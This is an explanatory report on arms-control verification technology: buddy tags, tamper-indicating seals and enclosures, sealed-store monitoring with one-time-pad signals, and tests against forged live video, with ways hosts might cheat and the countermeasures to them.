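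The tags are meant for inspections at short notice. Suppose a host has declared 100 warheads but has 110, and keeps 55 warheads and 50 tags at each of two sites. The inspectors announce that they are going to the first site. From then on, nothing may enter or leave, and the host has to switch on the tags within a short time limit. The host could cover the shortfall with five tags from the other site, but each tag's motion sensor would record the journey. When the inspectors arrive, they check that every tag is genuine and that nobody has tampered with it or moved it. They then count 55 warheads and 50 tags, which is a violation.

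If the two counts match, the inspectors have evidence that the site holds no more warheads than tags, and that the host has not brought in extra tags since the announcement. Inspectors can therefore check a limit on the whole arsenal by visiting one site at a time, without learning where each warhead has been. But they do not learn whether a particular warhead is the one they measured last year, so buddy tags may help enforce a cap on numbers but cannot link a measured warhead to its dismantlement. DeLand and colleagues did not explicitly consider monitored dismantlement.

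Reviewers repeatedly objected that a host could put mock-ups beside the tags and hide the real warheads elsewhere. DeLand and colleagues replied that the host would have to look after the untagged warheads in a parallel system, where a single discovery would expose the deception. They also suggested sealing the containers or measuring a random sample of the warheads, though both would lose some of the concept's main attraction, its low intrusiveness.

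The inspectors also have to be sure that the host did not drive the five extra warheads away before the inspection. Jordan proposed using sensors at the gates or a satellite image taken just before the announcement. These methods might work for missiles, but warheads are much smaller. The later project did not look at how to monitor the site.

The motion sensor has to detect even a very gentle theft without reacting to passing traffic. Jordan's prototype used three accelerometers and filtered out vibrations that were too fast or too slow to matter. It could detect an acceleration of 10 millionths of gravity. An object that accelerated at that rate for an hour would travel more than 600 metres, and Jordan argued that not even a state could move a tag that smoothly. In field tests, a loaded 60,000-pound lorry drove over a speed bump four feet from the sensor, and a locomotive passed 12 feet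 away at 45 miles per hour. After filtering, a signal of 10 millionths of gravity still stood out clearly from both.

The Sandia and Princeton prototype used a small commercial computer and a motion sensor that was not subject to US arms export controls. *Buddy Tag CONOPS and Requirements* (Brotz, DeLand and colleagues, 2015) requires the tag to raise an alarm if it moves more than one metre, but not if it moves less than 75 cm. DeLand and colleagues later called these distances arbitrary. The prototype's batteries lasted a little over a day, while the design goal was ten years. One reviewer pointed out that, unless the software also tracked rotation, a host might move the tag slightly, rotate it and move it again so that the movements appeared to cancel out.

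Glaser and Kütt (2020), in *Verifying Deep Reductions in the Nuclear Arsenals*, tested a newer motion detector indoors and outdoors. Glaser (2020), in *Warhead Monitoring & Verification*, showed the detector's filtered signal from a passing train alongside a simulated theft with an acceleration of 20 millionths of gravity. That acceleration is twice the one in Jordan's comparison, so these results do not show that the newer detector is more sensitive.

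A buddy tag also has to be hard to forge and hard to open. DeLand and colleagues planned to identify each one with a reflective particle tag and keep the electronics in a sealed metal box. According to their reviewers, the whole concept depends on how well those two protections work. In 2017 the team had not yet built a finished tag, and the last of its planned next steps was to study how someone might defeat it.

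## Seals and enclosures: showing that something was opened

A tag cannot show whether anyone has lifted a container's lid and changed what is inside. Inspectors rely on a seal to reveal this.

A seal gives inspectors evidence that something was opened, but it does little to keep an intruder out. Anyone with pliers can cut most seals, whereas a lock has to resist an intruder at least until the guards arrive. *New Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, Warner and colleagues, 2006) points out that tearing a seal off a door does not defeat it, because the inspector will notice that it is missing. To defeat it, an intruder has to leave behind a seal, either the original or a copy, that passes inspection.

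The value of a seal depends on its use protocol, the procedures for buying, storing, fitting, reading, removing and examining it. If an inspector checks only that a seal is present and has the right number, a copy will pass. The protocol must also cover false alarms. According to the Department of Energy's *Tags and seals for controlling nuclear materials* (1993), inspectors may fail to verify a seal because someone damaged it by accident, fitted it badly or miscopied its number. They might then measure the contents to check that nothing has changed. This works well for a drum of uranium but less well for a warhead, because a new measurement confirms only the warhead's type.

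### Three loop seals

In a loop seal, a wire or optical fibre runs through the container's fastening, and both ends finish inside a small body. Most of the practical experience with seals comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear material and verified 27,900 seals in 2021.

*The Process of Developing a New Passive Seal for Safeguards Use* (Enders, Baird and colleagues, 2021) describes the search for a successor to the International Atomic Energy Agency's metal cup seal, which had been in use in various forms for over 50 years. Before sending a seal out, staff melt solder inside the cup, scratch it and photograph the result. The inspector threads a wire through the fastening, brings the ends into the cup and snaps the two halves together. On a later visit, the inspector can read the number and feel for odd marks but cannot see the solder. To verify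 the seal, the inspector cuts the wire and takes the seal back to headquarters in Vienna, where staff open it and compare the solder and scratches with the photograph.

The seal needs no power because any evidence of tampering is in its metal and wire. The material costs about a dollar, but checking the seals occupies about two staff, whose judgement is partly subjective, as Heidi Smartt of Sandia told Nuclear Engineering International. The delay before a seal is checked would also be a problem in warhead dismantlement. If staff in Vienna discovered a forgery three weeks after the inspector removed the seal, the plant might already have taken the warhead apart.

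Inspectors can read a passive fibre-optic seal, such as the Cobra, without removing it. Its loop is a bundle of fine optical strands. The inspector passes the bundle through the fastening and pushes both ends into a clear plastic body, where a blade cuts some of the strands at random. Light shone through the loop then produces a pattern of bright and dark spots on the face of the seal, which the inspector photographs and compares with another photograph taken at the next visit. An intruder who cut the loop would have to rejoin the strands well enough to restore the pattern, and a replacement seal would have a different pattern. To remove the seal, the inspector cuts the loop and throws the seal away.

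The seal has no battery, but the inspector needs a light source, a camera and the reference image. The Department of Energy described a larger, related seal, the Python, which also has a reflective particle tag in its body, so a forger would have to reproduce the particles as well as the strands.

An electronic fibre-optic seal repeatedly sends light through a loop of fibre and records the time whenever the light stops or returns. The inspector closes the loop and starts the log. If the host has to open the container between visits, its staff can close the loop again afterwards, and the log will show both the opening and the closing. The inspector later downloads the log with a reader and compares it with the openings the host declared. The inspector can then remove the seal and use it again.

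An electronic seal stores its evidence in memory, so inspectors have to know that the log is genuine and came from their own seal. In a check the Department of Energy described for an early electronic seal, the reader sends a random number, the seal encrypts it with a secret key and returns the result, and the reader compares that result with the correct answer. The number is different each time, so an intruder cannot pass the check by replaying an old answer. But the intruder might try to extract the key or alter the log, so the housing also needs protection.

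| Seal | Where the evidence is | Power in the seal | How inspectors verify it | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal cup | Solder, scratches and wire | None | By opening it at headquarters | $1 for materials |
| Passive fibre-optic loop (Cobra) | Pattern of cut strands | None | On site, with a light and camera | $100 |
| Electronic fibre-optic loop | Log in the seal's memory | Continuous, usually a battery | On site with a reader, or remotely if connected | Up to a few thousand dollars |

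The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that a new passive seal is gradually replacing the metal cup seal. The new seal is made of aluminium and polycarbonate, with a unique pattern etched into the surface. The inspector takes three reference photographs with a special reader when fitting it, and later compares new photographs with them on site. A new electronic seal has also started to replace the Electronic Optical Sealing System, and was in use at eight facilities in four countries by mid-2025. Engineers finished designing a wireless version in 2024.

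The wireless version might save inspectors from walking up to each container, but the host at a warhead site has more reason to object to radio transmitters than the operator of a civil fuel store does. The passive seal looks easier to adapt to warheads, although the host would still have to let inspectors bring in a camera and take their photographs away.

### Why the walls matter

Even a perfect seal on a container's lid can't show that someone got in through the base. The host could cut a panel out of the base, remove the contents and weld the panel back, leaving the seal genuine and intact. A host could similarly get into a sealed storeroom through a wall.

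A tamper-indicating enclosure is meant to reveal this kind of entry (Smartt and Gastelum, 2015). In *Tamper-Indicating Enclosures, A Current Survey*, Smartt and Gastelum write that enclosures are as important as seals, but that research on them had lagged. They classify enclosures by size, by what they detect and by how inspectors read them, though these categories overlap.

The smallest enclosure is the housing of a seal, camera or other device. If a host can drill into an electronic seal and reach its memory, an intact fibre loop doesn't protect it. Some housings have optical fibres in their walls, and drilling through a fibre interrupts the light. Others are made of ceramic or glass, which shatters into fragments that are hard to reassemble. A newer version of the Cobra seal has hematite particles in its body, so drilling disturbs their arrangement.

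The next size up is the container or equipment cabinet. If the inspectors own it, they can choose its material and coating. The IAEA, for instance, powder-coats its cabinets so that repairs are easier to see. A warhead container normally belongs to the host, and the inspectors may have to accept a standard design they cannot modify.

A whole room can also be an enclosure. Inspectors might coat its walls, floor and ceiling with a material that is difficult to repair invisibly, and fit seals to its doors. They could instead use microwave or infrared sensors to detect entry.

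Most methods detect damage to the enclosure's shell, either because a breach leaves a visible mark or because an instrument can find the repair. Other enclosures record a breach as it happens, for example when it interrupts a light signal. A third group monitors the interior for light, vapour or a change in pressure. These interior sensors work only in suitable conditions. For example, a pressure sensor won't detect a hole if the pressure is the same inside and outside.

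Conditions inside a container can also return to normal after someone opens it. If someone opens a dark container and then closes it, it will be dark again when the inspectors arrive. A light sensor that shows only the current reading would miss the opening, so it needs a log that nobody can erase or alter.

| Method | Typical use | What it detects | How inspectors read it | Power between visits |
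|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anodised aluminium | Device housing | Broken surface | By eye | No |
| Patterned shrink wrap | Container | Broken or replaced film | Photograph | No |
| Eddy currents | Metal container | Cut, drilled or rewelded wall | Probe and earlier scan | No |
| Flash thermography | Container or room wall | Change in the wall's structure | Heat lamp and thermal camera | No |
| Conductive fabric | Container, including large ones | Penetration of the fabric | Electrical signal or log | Yes |
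| Light or pressure sensor | Inside a closed container | Change in conditions | Log | Yes |

In 2024 IAEA inspectors used a laser mapping system to check the containment of dry storage casks for spent fuel in Canada. Another laser system monitors a whole storage area for intrusions, so inspectors can avoid sealing each cask separately. By the end of 2024 the IAEA had installed this second system at five facilities in four countries. In a warhead bunker it would probably be easier to use than a separate enclosure for every container, but people doing legitimate work there would also set it off.

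### How inspectors read a surface

Anodised aluminium is the simplest to inspect. An electrical or chemical process turns the metal's surface into aluminium oxide, which has a different texture and crystal structure. A cut or drill hole breaks this layer and exposes the metal underneath. Inspectors can see the damage without a power source or special reader if it is large enough and they look in the right place. The IAEA uses anodised housings for some of its cameras and electronic seals.

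Patterned shrink wrap gives an ordinary container a random surface. The inspectors wrap it in layers of clear film printed with different ink patterns, then heat the film. The layers shrink unevenly, so the patterns overlap differently each time. The inspectors photograph the overlap and compare it with a new photograph at the next visit. If the host cuts the film off and rewraps the container, the patterns will not line up in the same way. The randomness is essential because Johnston's team had opened and reclosed consumer packages with plain shrink film without leaving obvious permanent evidence.

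Eddy-current scanning is more useful when the host will not allow a coating or wrapping. The inspector holds a coil carrying an alternating current close to a metal wall. The coil's magnetic field induces small circular currents, called eddy currents, in the metal, and their magnetic field changes the electrical signal in the coil. The signal depends on how well the metal conducts electricity and how it responds to magnetic fields. Drilling, plugging or rewelding the wall alters these properties, so a scan of the repaired area will differ from the earlier one.

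The frequency determines how far into the metal the currents reach. The depth at which they fall to about 37% of their strength at the surface is

$$\delta=\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{\pi f\mu}}$$

where $\rho$ is the metal's electrical resistivity, $f$ is the frequency and $\mu$ is its magnetic permeability. For a typical non-magnetic stainless steel, $\delta$ is about 14 mm at 1,000 hertz and 1.4 mm at 100,000 hertz. At the lower frequency, the field could pass through a thin container wall and respond to metal inside, which a warhead host would not like. The higher frequency keeps most of the current in the wall and shows finer detail. A repair made from outside has to reach the outer surface, so a shallow scan might be enough to find it.

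Scanning takes time, though. A drum 60 cm across and 90 cm tall has a surface of about 2.3 square metres. If a probe covers a strip 1 cm wide and moves at 10 cm a second, a full scan takes about 38 minutes, and 100 drums would take more than 60 hours. Inspectors would probably scan a random sample of containers or use a wider array of coils.

Flash thermography can cover more of a wall at once. An inspector briefly heats the surface and watches it cool through a thermal camera. A filled hole or a new panel may cool at a different rate from the wall around it, even if paint hides the join.

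Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Whole Container Seal surrounds the container with conductive fabric, and small electronic nodes measure the fabric's resistance. A hole changes the path of the current and therefore the resistance. The fabric covers the back and underside of the container as well as the parts that inspectors can see, and the seal can report a penetration immediately. It needs power for as long as the container is in storage. A small hole will change the resistance only slightly, so the electronics have to detect that change without reacting to temperature or to movement of the fabric.

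### Storing a secret instead of an alarm

Johnston and colleagues on the Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos thought the basic design of conventional seals was flawed because a seal has to preserve evidence of an intrusion until an inspector arrives. The intruder may have months to repair the damage, erase an electronic alarm or fit a counterfeit seal.

One proposed design, the "anti-evidence" seal, stores a secret that the inspectors also know when they fit it. Opening the container destroys the secret. If the seal can still produce it at the next visit, the container has stayed closed. An intruder gains nothing by repairing the seal or copying its hardware, because the secret would still be missing.

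Their Time Trap prototype is a small electronic device that goes inside the container:

1. When the user switches it on, it chooses a random key from 65,535 possibilities. Whoever checks the seal later will need the same key.
2. Every minute, it combines the key with the time to calculate a two-letter code. The display stays blank.
3. When a light sensor detects that the container is open, the device erases the key within microseconds, followed by parts of the formula. The display then permanently shows the time of the opening and the code for that minute.
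4. The inspector opens the container, checks that the time on the display is correct and compares the code with the expected one.

Suppose the host opens the container on Tuesday and the inspectors come on Friday. The display will still show Tuesday. The host could replace the device with a copy that shows Friday's time, but without the key it would have to guess the code. The code has two letters, each from a set of 13, so a guess has a 1 in 169 chance of being right, or about 0.6%.

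A longer code would be harder to guess, but only if the key were longer too. With a two-letter code, about 390 of the 65,535 possible keys would produce the code the host saw on Tuesday, so the host could not tell which was correct. A six-letter code has 4.8 million possible values, so a host that knew the whole formula and tried every key would probably find only one that matched, and could use it to calculate Friday's code. A modern seal would need a much longer key, which is easy to store on a chip.

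The parts for one Time Trap cost $8 at 2006 retail prices. The device can monitor 14 more sensors, checking them in an unpredictable order. One option is a magnetic sensor that detects when a magnet on the lid moves. The sensor can detect a change of about 200 nanotesla, compared with roughly 55,000 nanotesla for the Earth's field, so an intruder would struggle to fool it by holding another magnet nearby.

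Johnston and colleagues built four other prototypes on the same principle. In one, designed for trucks, a handheld unit outside the truck sends a password by radio to a seal inside. The unit chooses one of a fictitious trucking company's 135 slogans at the start, and the inspector hears that slogan if the truck has stayed closed. After an intrusion the inspector hears a different one, so the intruder gets no hint that the seal has detected anything. Another seal has a complicated colour pattern painted on its inside and a sensor that detects if the pattern moves or a tool comes between the two.

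Headquarters can also help check inspectors' work by not telling them the expected code, so that they cannot fill in the report without visiting the container.

Anti-evidence makes an intrusion harder to cover up afterwards, but it does not help if the sensor misses the intrusion. For example, a host might open a container in complete darkness to avoid triggering its light sensor. It might also try to read the key from the chip before anything triggers the erasure. Johnston and colleagues rated the security of their prototypes from medium to high, but called these ratings speculation because none of the designs was finished.

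*New tamper-detecting seal is tough to fool* (Salem, 2015) describes Sandia's SecuritySeal, a film that sticks to the container and contains an electrical network. The seal derives its secret key from small, uncontrolled differences in its own electrical properties, rather than storing the key as an ordinary number. If someone lifts or slides the film, the network's resistance changes and the seal no longer derives the same key. A reader can then detect the wrong response from a distance. The prototype was a little larger than a credit card.

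Washington State University's *New technology safeguards radioactive weapons and waste* describes an optical seal. A specially shaped laser beam scatters off nanoparticles in a polymer seal and forms a recognisable picture. Tampering disturbs the particles and makes the picture disappear. One seal could produce ten different pictures with ten kinds of laser light, and a forger would have to reproduce all of them. Inspectors would have to bring a laser, which would need the host's approval if the seal were near a warhead.

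### A seal that turns black

In February 2024 Sandia announced Puck, a prototype disc the size of the metal cup seal, meant to make tampering obvious at a glance. The team wanted to make inspection faster and less subjective than it was with the old seals, according to *Color-changing materials could safeguard nuclear material, other valuable substances* (Rappe, 2024).

Puck contains chopped, coloured water beads soaked in a solution of L-DOPA, inside a clear plastic shell that keeps air out. If someone drills into the shell, oxygen reaches the solution and the L-DOPA irreversibly forms a dark substance. The random arrangement of the beads also identifies the seal.

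The hardest part of the design was getting the wire through the shell without letting in air. Soft plugs close around the wire as the inspector pushes it in. Inside, small teeth let it slide only inward, as in a cable tie. If someone pulls hard enough to get it out, a weak plastic cone collapses and lets air into the beads.

White, Parada and colleagues (2024), in *Puck Passive Loop Seal*, assembled 83 seals of this design. One turned black by itself after leaving the oxygen-free chamber where the team made it, and four more did so after the team inserted the wires. The team then tested the design against requirements that the IAEA had drawn up for a new seal:

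| Test | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping | 1, 2 and 3 m; the IAEA asked for 1.2 m | No sign of damage |
| Crushing | Up to 350 lb, in two directions | No sign of damage |
| Heat and cold | −30 to 70°C for up to 4 days; the IAEA asked for −50 to 150°C for up to 3 years | No visible change up to 40°C, but darkening at 55 and 70°C |
| Ultraviolet light | Up to 500 hours, with the lamp going on and off | Darkening |
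| Radiation | Eight seals without wires, 12 days near a plutonium–beryllium neutron source | Those touching the source turned almost completely black; those 6 to 8 inches away looked like an unexposed seal |

The seals that had darkened in the heat still turned black within one or two hours when the team drilled a 1/16-inch hole in them. The seals 6 to 8 inches from the radiation source turned black within 30 minutes of drilling. But the seals directly under the source were already so dark that drilling made no visible difference, and an inspector could not have told whether anyone had tampered with them.

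The more distant seals received about 100 millirem an hour, or roughly 29 rem over the 12 days. At 1 millirem an hour, a seal would take a little over three years to receive the same dose. The comparison is only a rough guide to Puck's behavior on a warhead container, because the type of radiation and the dose rate may both matter.

Aging was a bigger problem. Even at room temperature, the seals with plugs darkened enough within three or four months that an inspector could mistake them for tampered ones. The team tried different fillings, layers and a coat of clear nail polish, but none helped much. Only seals without plugs lasted more than four months, but they cannot hold a wire. White and colleagues suspect that the rubbery plug material dries out and becomes porous, letting in small amounts of air.

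The size of the ageing study is unclear because the paper describes 17 designs with five seals of each, while White (2024), in slides also called *Puck Passive Loop Seal*, lists 14. White counted about 20 false alarms after 128 days, or about 24% of the seals if there were 17 designs and 29% if there were 14. A treaty inspector who visits once or twice a year could not use a seal with that record. White suggested that the pattern of ageing might be hard to counterfeit, but it would keep changing between visits.

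Puck detects air, and its makers assemble it in a chamber without oxygen. A host might also defeat the seal by putting an oxygen-free bag around it, opening it inside the bag and repairing the shell before any air reached the beads. White and colleagues describe no test of this.

The material may be better suited to enclosures, which do not need a wire through the wall and so might avoid the ageing problem caused by the plugs. Sandia has built enclosures from acrylic tubes of different diameters, and a dark patch on the wall could show where someone drilled.

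The team planned to look for a better plug material and was working with Oak Ridge on a larger seal with a chip inside. The chip would let inspectors identify the seal from a distance and would monitor whether the wire was intact. The IAEA had already chosen its own passive seal, so Puck is unlikely to replace the agency's metal cup seal.

### What a warhead container allows

In June 1993 the Department of Energy tested seven kinds of tags and seals on real containers at a uranium plant near Piketon, Ohio. One of the containers was the AT-400R, which was being developed to hold fissile material for a programme to dismantle nuclear weapons safely. To fit loop seals to its lid, the team had to drill through the heads of 12 bolts and raise them with washers. The inner vessel had a welded lid with nowhere to attach a loop, so the team used tamper-evident tape and ground part of the vessel flat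 to make it stick.

Modifications such as drilling a bolt or grinding a rim are easy on a prototype, but on a container that already holds a warhead they would require a new safety assessment and probably a different container. Treaty designers would do better to design attachment points into the container before production starts.

Ordinary handling can break a seal too. Stacking another container on an AT-400R might crush a seal on top, and a seal hanging from the side could catch on something. The Department of Energy judged the Python's body too large for the lid bolts, and recommended shrink wrap only for the inner vessel because it would probably tear on the outside. Protective covers help, and a second type of seal can serve as a backup if the first breaks.

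The trial also included a steel cylinder for uranium hexafluoride, which operators repeatedly heat to about 220°F. The cylinder's surface rusts, so adhesive tags were unsuitable for it, and the department doubted that an electronic loop seal would survive the heat. A warhead container should face milder conditions, but its seals may still have to last for years with little maintenance.

High explosive further limits the choice of seals and enclosures. Shrink wrap needs heat, eddy-current probes induce electric currents, and wireless seals transmit radio energy. The host would have to show that each was safe near that particular warhead, even if the equipment failed. Even where the physical risk is tiny, approval may take so long that a simpler passive seal is more practical. Wrapping and scanning the container while it is empty can avoid this problem, but inspectors then need to be present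 when the host loads it.

Johnston and colleagues note that no electronic seal can reliably distinguish a failed battery from tampering. The Time Trap erases its key if the voltage falls too far, because an intruder may deliberately remove the battery or lower its voltage. Inspectors then have to treat a flat battery as a possible intrusion. The IAEA reports availability above 99.9% for its electronic seals, cameras and other monitoring systems, counting failures per use. At a failure rate of one in 1,000, if inspectors read 500 electronic seals in a store once a year, they would find an unexplained failure about every two years. That rate is for regularly maintained equipment, and a sealed bunker may not allow regular maintenance.

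Finally, inspectors cannot reach every surface they need to examine. A container's base is on the floor and its back may be against a wall, while a room's outer walls may be underground. Conductive fabric or sensors can cover these places, but they need a power supply, which the host may not want beside a warhead. Without them, staff may have to lift each container so that inspectors can scan the underside, which adds a handling operation and another chance to damage the seal.

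## Cameras and sensors: watching between inspections

If inspectors check a seal twice a year, a warhead may be gone for months before they discover that the seal was opened. Continuous sensors can alert inspectors while the container is still nearby, and a cheating host would have to hide the opening as it happens rather than afterwards.

Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002), in *The "Town Crier" Approach to Monitoring*, point out that an intruder can block an instant alarm, and the people listening for it will think that all is well. One of the two custody systems that Los Alamos demonstrated in 1999 therefore sent a regular signal for as long as nothing was wrong.

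### A camera on every container

The Integrated Facility Monitoring System follows containers through the dismantlement plant. Security cameras usually watch a room. In this system a small camera rides on each container and films only the seal and a narrow area around it, so inspectors can watch the seal for the whole journey without seeing the plant. Gerdes and colleagues describe the journey roughly as follows:

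1. The host's staff fit a seal, an infrared tag and the small camera. Inspectors watch through another camera on a cart, and can ask staff to repeat the work if they don't like what they see.
2. The container camera transmits to a station outside the plant, where the inspectors sit. Software alerts them if the picture of the seal changes substantially.
3. A forklift takes the container to the declared disassembly room. If it does not arrive within the allotted time, the software raises an alarm.
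4. Two cameras and two infrared receivers at the door record the arrival. The tag flashes its serial number, which the receivers can read from 4 to 7 metres away.
5. Staff remove the seal and the container camera in view of the other cameras, and the container goes in. No video leaves the room during disassembly.
6. When containers come out, staff fit new seals and cameras to those that hold accountable items.

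An infrared lamp lights the seal, and a filter keeps ordinary room light out of the camera so that passing shadows don't look like tampering.

The equipment passed a nuclear explosive safety review, and most of it was commercial. The demonstrations showed only that the system could work in an operating plant. Gerdes and colleagues believed that close-up video would make seals much harder to defeat, but acknowledged that nobody had tested this thoroughly. Manufacturers had not designed the existing seals for continuous filming.

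### Magnets in a blanket

The second system, the Magazine Transparency System, monitors a closed store. Staff cover each container with a blanket that has a battery-free radio tag and two to eight strong magnets sewn into it, the magnets at random angles. A magnetometer in the store measures the combined magnetic field to within one nanotesla. Moving a magnet by a few millimetres or turning it by a tenth of a degree changes the reading. One magnetometer can detect changes up to about 20 metres away.

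A low-light camera watches the same containers, a reader checks the radio tags, and staff scan the barcode on each seal when a container enters or leaves. A notebook computer inside the store analyses the data. The video and sensor readings stay in the store until someone opens it, which should make the system easier for a host to accept than a live video feed.

The only thing that leaves is the "All OK" signal, which is one byte a second. Before the store closes, the inspectors load a one-time pad into the computer. This is a long list of random bytes that only they have. Each second the computer sends the next byte on the list, and the inspectors' own computer compares it with their copy. No byte on the list is ever reused, so a year of monitoring needs

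$$1\ \text{byte/s}\times 60\times 60\times 24\times 365 = 31{,}536{,}000\ \text{bytes}\approx 31.5\ \text{MB}$$

Even in 2001, a removable disk could hold several years' worth of random bytes, at one byte per second. Because the bytes are random, a host that has recorded every previous one still has to guess the next. It has a 1 in 256 chance of guessing one byte correctly, and about a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of guessing every byte correctly for ten seconds.

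| What the inspectors receive | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The expected byte each second | The sensors have detected nothing unusual |
| Bytes from further along the pad | The computer has detected an event and skipped ahead to report it |
| Bytes that match no nearby part of the pad | A fault, or someone else transmitting |
| Nothing | A fault, a blocked signal or an attack on the computer |

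If the signals stop for longer than an attack would take, inspectors have to treat the silence as an intrusion. They cannot tell from these signals what happened. To find out, they have to open the store and review the recorded video and sensor readings, but after a real intrusion they cannot be sure those records are genuine.

The host could try to steal the pad from the computer, but unless it had fooled the sensors, it would have one second to reach the computer, copy the pad, block the real signal and start sending its own. If it could fool the sensors, it would not need the pad, because the computer would keep sending genuine "All OK" bytes while the host removed a warhead. The host also supplies the computer and could have altered it in advance, so inspectors choose at random which of several identical units to install.

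Johnston and colleagues later built a rough version for a truck out of two notebook computers and some cheap sensors, several of them made for school science lessons. Over 171 hours, nearly all with the truck parked, the receiver missed one signal out of 616,322. The system detected all 16 intrusions in those runs and another 30 in shorter ones. But each intrusion was simply one person entering the cargo area, so the tests did not cover subtler attempts.

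At that rate of loss, a store would miss about 51 signals a year, or roughly one a week. A single missing second therefore can't count as an intrusion, or the inspectors would be opening the store every week. They need to allow a longer gap before treating it as an intrusion, and the store has to be built so that breaking in takes longer than that gap. Sending the same byte over two different channels would also help, since only one has to get through.

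The "All OK" signal carries no readings. For cases where inspectors need the readings, Johnston, Timmons and Warner (2007), in *Protecting Nuclear Safeguards Monitoring Data from Tampering*, proposed a cipher based on the one-time pad to protect them.

### Is the feed live, and is it local?

A host could deceive inspectors by sending them a recording, or live pictures of a mock-up somewhere else. Gerdes and colleagues proposed separate tests to detect the two methods.

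To check that a feed is live, inspectors stop work without warning and ask for something unpredictable. An employee might have to wave with the left hand, hold up a particular card at a particular angle or shine a torch on the scene. Inspectors can test other sensors in the same way, for instance by having staff hold up an infrared tag whose serial number only the inspectors know. If the store is closed, they can bring a magnet within 10 metres, without telling the host its strength or direction beforehand, and wait for the "All OK" signal to skip.

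Inspectors can check that the feed comes from the right building by asking someone to spray a small spot of paint on a wall in view of the cameras. If they can enter soon afterwards, they check that the paint is fresh and compare the spot with the video. Spray paint has blurred edges that are difficult to reproduce quickly. A chip knocked out of the concrete with a chisel would be even harder to copy.

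Inspectors can also use the travel time of signals, without help from the host's staff. In the Pantex demonstration, a small screen beside the door cameras showed a video feed that the inspectors chose, and a mirror put that screen in a corner of one camera's view. The inspectors could then time how long their pictures took to come back. A light that they flash at random moments would give a more precise result.

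Suppose the flash reappears in the video after a delay $T$. The command travelled a distance $d$ to the camera at speed $v$, the equipment took a time $\tau$ to respond, and the picture travelled the same distance back:

$$T=\frac{2d}{v}+\tau \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad d=\frac{v(T-\tau)}{2}\le\frac{vT}{2}$$

The camera can be no further away than half the delay multiplied by the signal speed. For a delay of 20 microseconds and signals at the speed of light,

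$$d\le\frac{(3\times10^{8}\ \text{m/s})\times(20\times10^{-6}\ \text{s})}{2}=3{,}000\ \text{m}$$

Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, which would give 2 km. The inspectors should still use 3 km, because the host might have a faster radio link. They should be equally careful about subtracting the processing time. If the equipment really takes 15 microseconds, the camera is only 750 metres away, but the host might have replaced the equipment with something faster.

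The host can add delay but cannot remove it, so a short delay is good evidence that the responding device is close. A long delay may have an innocent cause. Proposals to locate AI chips by how quickly they respond rely on the same principle.

The test works only if the inspectors' station is near the plant and the video equipment is fast. A digital camera that takes 40 milliseconds to compress and send a frame could only place the scene within 6,000 km, so inspectors today would probably need a separate light sensor with a direct connection. Even a perfect result would not rule out a mock-up in the building next door, though the paint test might.

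### Forged video in 2026

Gerdes and colleagues knew that a host might splice recorded pictures into a live feed. They thought that matching the light, shadows and edges in real time would be very difficult with 2001 technology, and that a frame-by-frame examination would probably reveal the splice. Inspectors could also ask for one of the door cameras to turn at a random moment, forcing a forger to show the scene from a new angle.

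That judgement is now out of date, at least for an inspector watching a screen. *StreamErase* (Dong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that removes a chosen object from streaming video, along with its shadow and reflections, and fills in the background. The system runs on a single graphics processor at 26 frames a second with a delay of 0.87 seconds. *LiveEdit* (2026) describes a similar way to change part of a live video without altering the rest.

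Turning the camera is also a weaker test than it was. *FastFrames* (Chou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) generates video that responds to a moving viewpoint 36 milliseconds after a new input, and people only start to notice a delay at about 50 to 60 milliseconds.

Erasing part of a picture is the greater threat to the gesture test. A real employee can wave at the real camera with the left hand while software removes the forklift behind them. The paint test has the same problem because software can erase an object and leave the real wall, paint and building in the picture.

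Unpredictable requests are still useful against some forgeries. Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, ran 108 live video sessions with six people. In two-thirds of the sessions, software replaced the person's face with someone else's. When the people sat still, an automatic detector gave a fake session a higher score than a genuine one 87.8% of the time. This rose to 98.8% when they had to turn their heads, cover part of their faces or make other gestures on request.

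But gestures that covered part of the face made one of the two face-swapping programs harder to detect, probably because that program had a feature for handling hands and other objects in front of the face. The fake sessions also took about a second longer to complete each request, but a host could hide this delay by responding slowly from the start. These were free programs running on one computer, whereas a state could spend years building a forgery system for a particular corridor.

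Examining the recording closely might still reveal an erased object. In two sets of test videos, the backgrounds that Dong and colleagues' system filled in differed from the real ones by roughly 2% and 7.5% of the full brightness range. An inspector with earlier pictures of the same wall might notice differences of that size. But the host also has plenty of real footage of the wall, and a fixed camera makes erasing an object easier.

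The timing test looks more robust, because 36 milliseconds is 1,800 times longer than 20 microseconds. A feed that passed entirely through one of these systems would fail, but the host could forge only part of the picture and send the pixels that show the inspectors' light straight through. If the light flashed over the whole scene, the forged part would have to brighten at the right moment too, but a host that had filmed the effect of the same lamp beforehand might be able to add it with fast electronics.

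*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) considers the same threat to remote video inspections of data centres. It recommends giving each camera a cryptographic key, so that an auditor can confirm which camera the pictures came from, and placing each camera in view of another. If a camera signs each frame on capture, the host cannot edit the video later without invalidating the signature, but it could still put a high-resolution screen in front of the lens or extract the key.

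### Laser curtains

Avellar and Grunewald also suggest adding a laser curtain, so that the host has to deceive two kinds of sensor at once. The IAEA uses such a system in spent fuel stores. *Laser Curtain for Containment and Tracking* (Sequeira, Wolfart and colleagues, 2021) describes how its rotating scanners send out laser pulses and time the reflections. The distance to an object is again half the delay multiplied by the speed of light. The scanners have a range of up to 200 metres and an accuracy of 3 cm, which corresponds to timing each pulse to about 0.2 billionths of a second.

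A computer combines the laser scans into a three-dimensional picture 5 to 20 times a second. Inspectors divide the space into zones, which can be as small as one container's parking place. When something larger than a set size enters a zone, the system records an event and can switch on a camera. Inspectors then compare the sequence of events with the operator's declared movements. Because the lasers provide their own light, shadows and changes in lighting affect them much less than they affect video.

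*Using Laser Scanners as Smart Sensors to Detect and Categorize Entry/Exit Events* (Richir, Dransart and Buchet, 2017) describes two scanners over the door of a plutonium store. The scanners let the operator use the store when no inspector is there. The order in which something crosses the scanners' two laser curtains shows whether it is going in or out.

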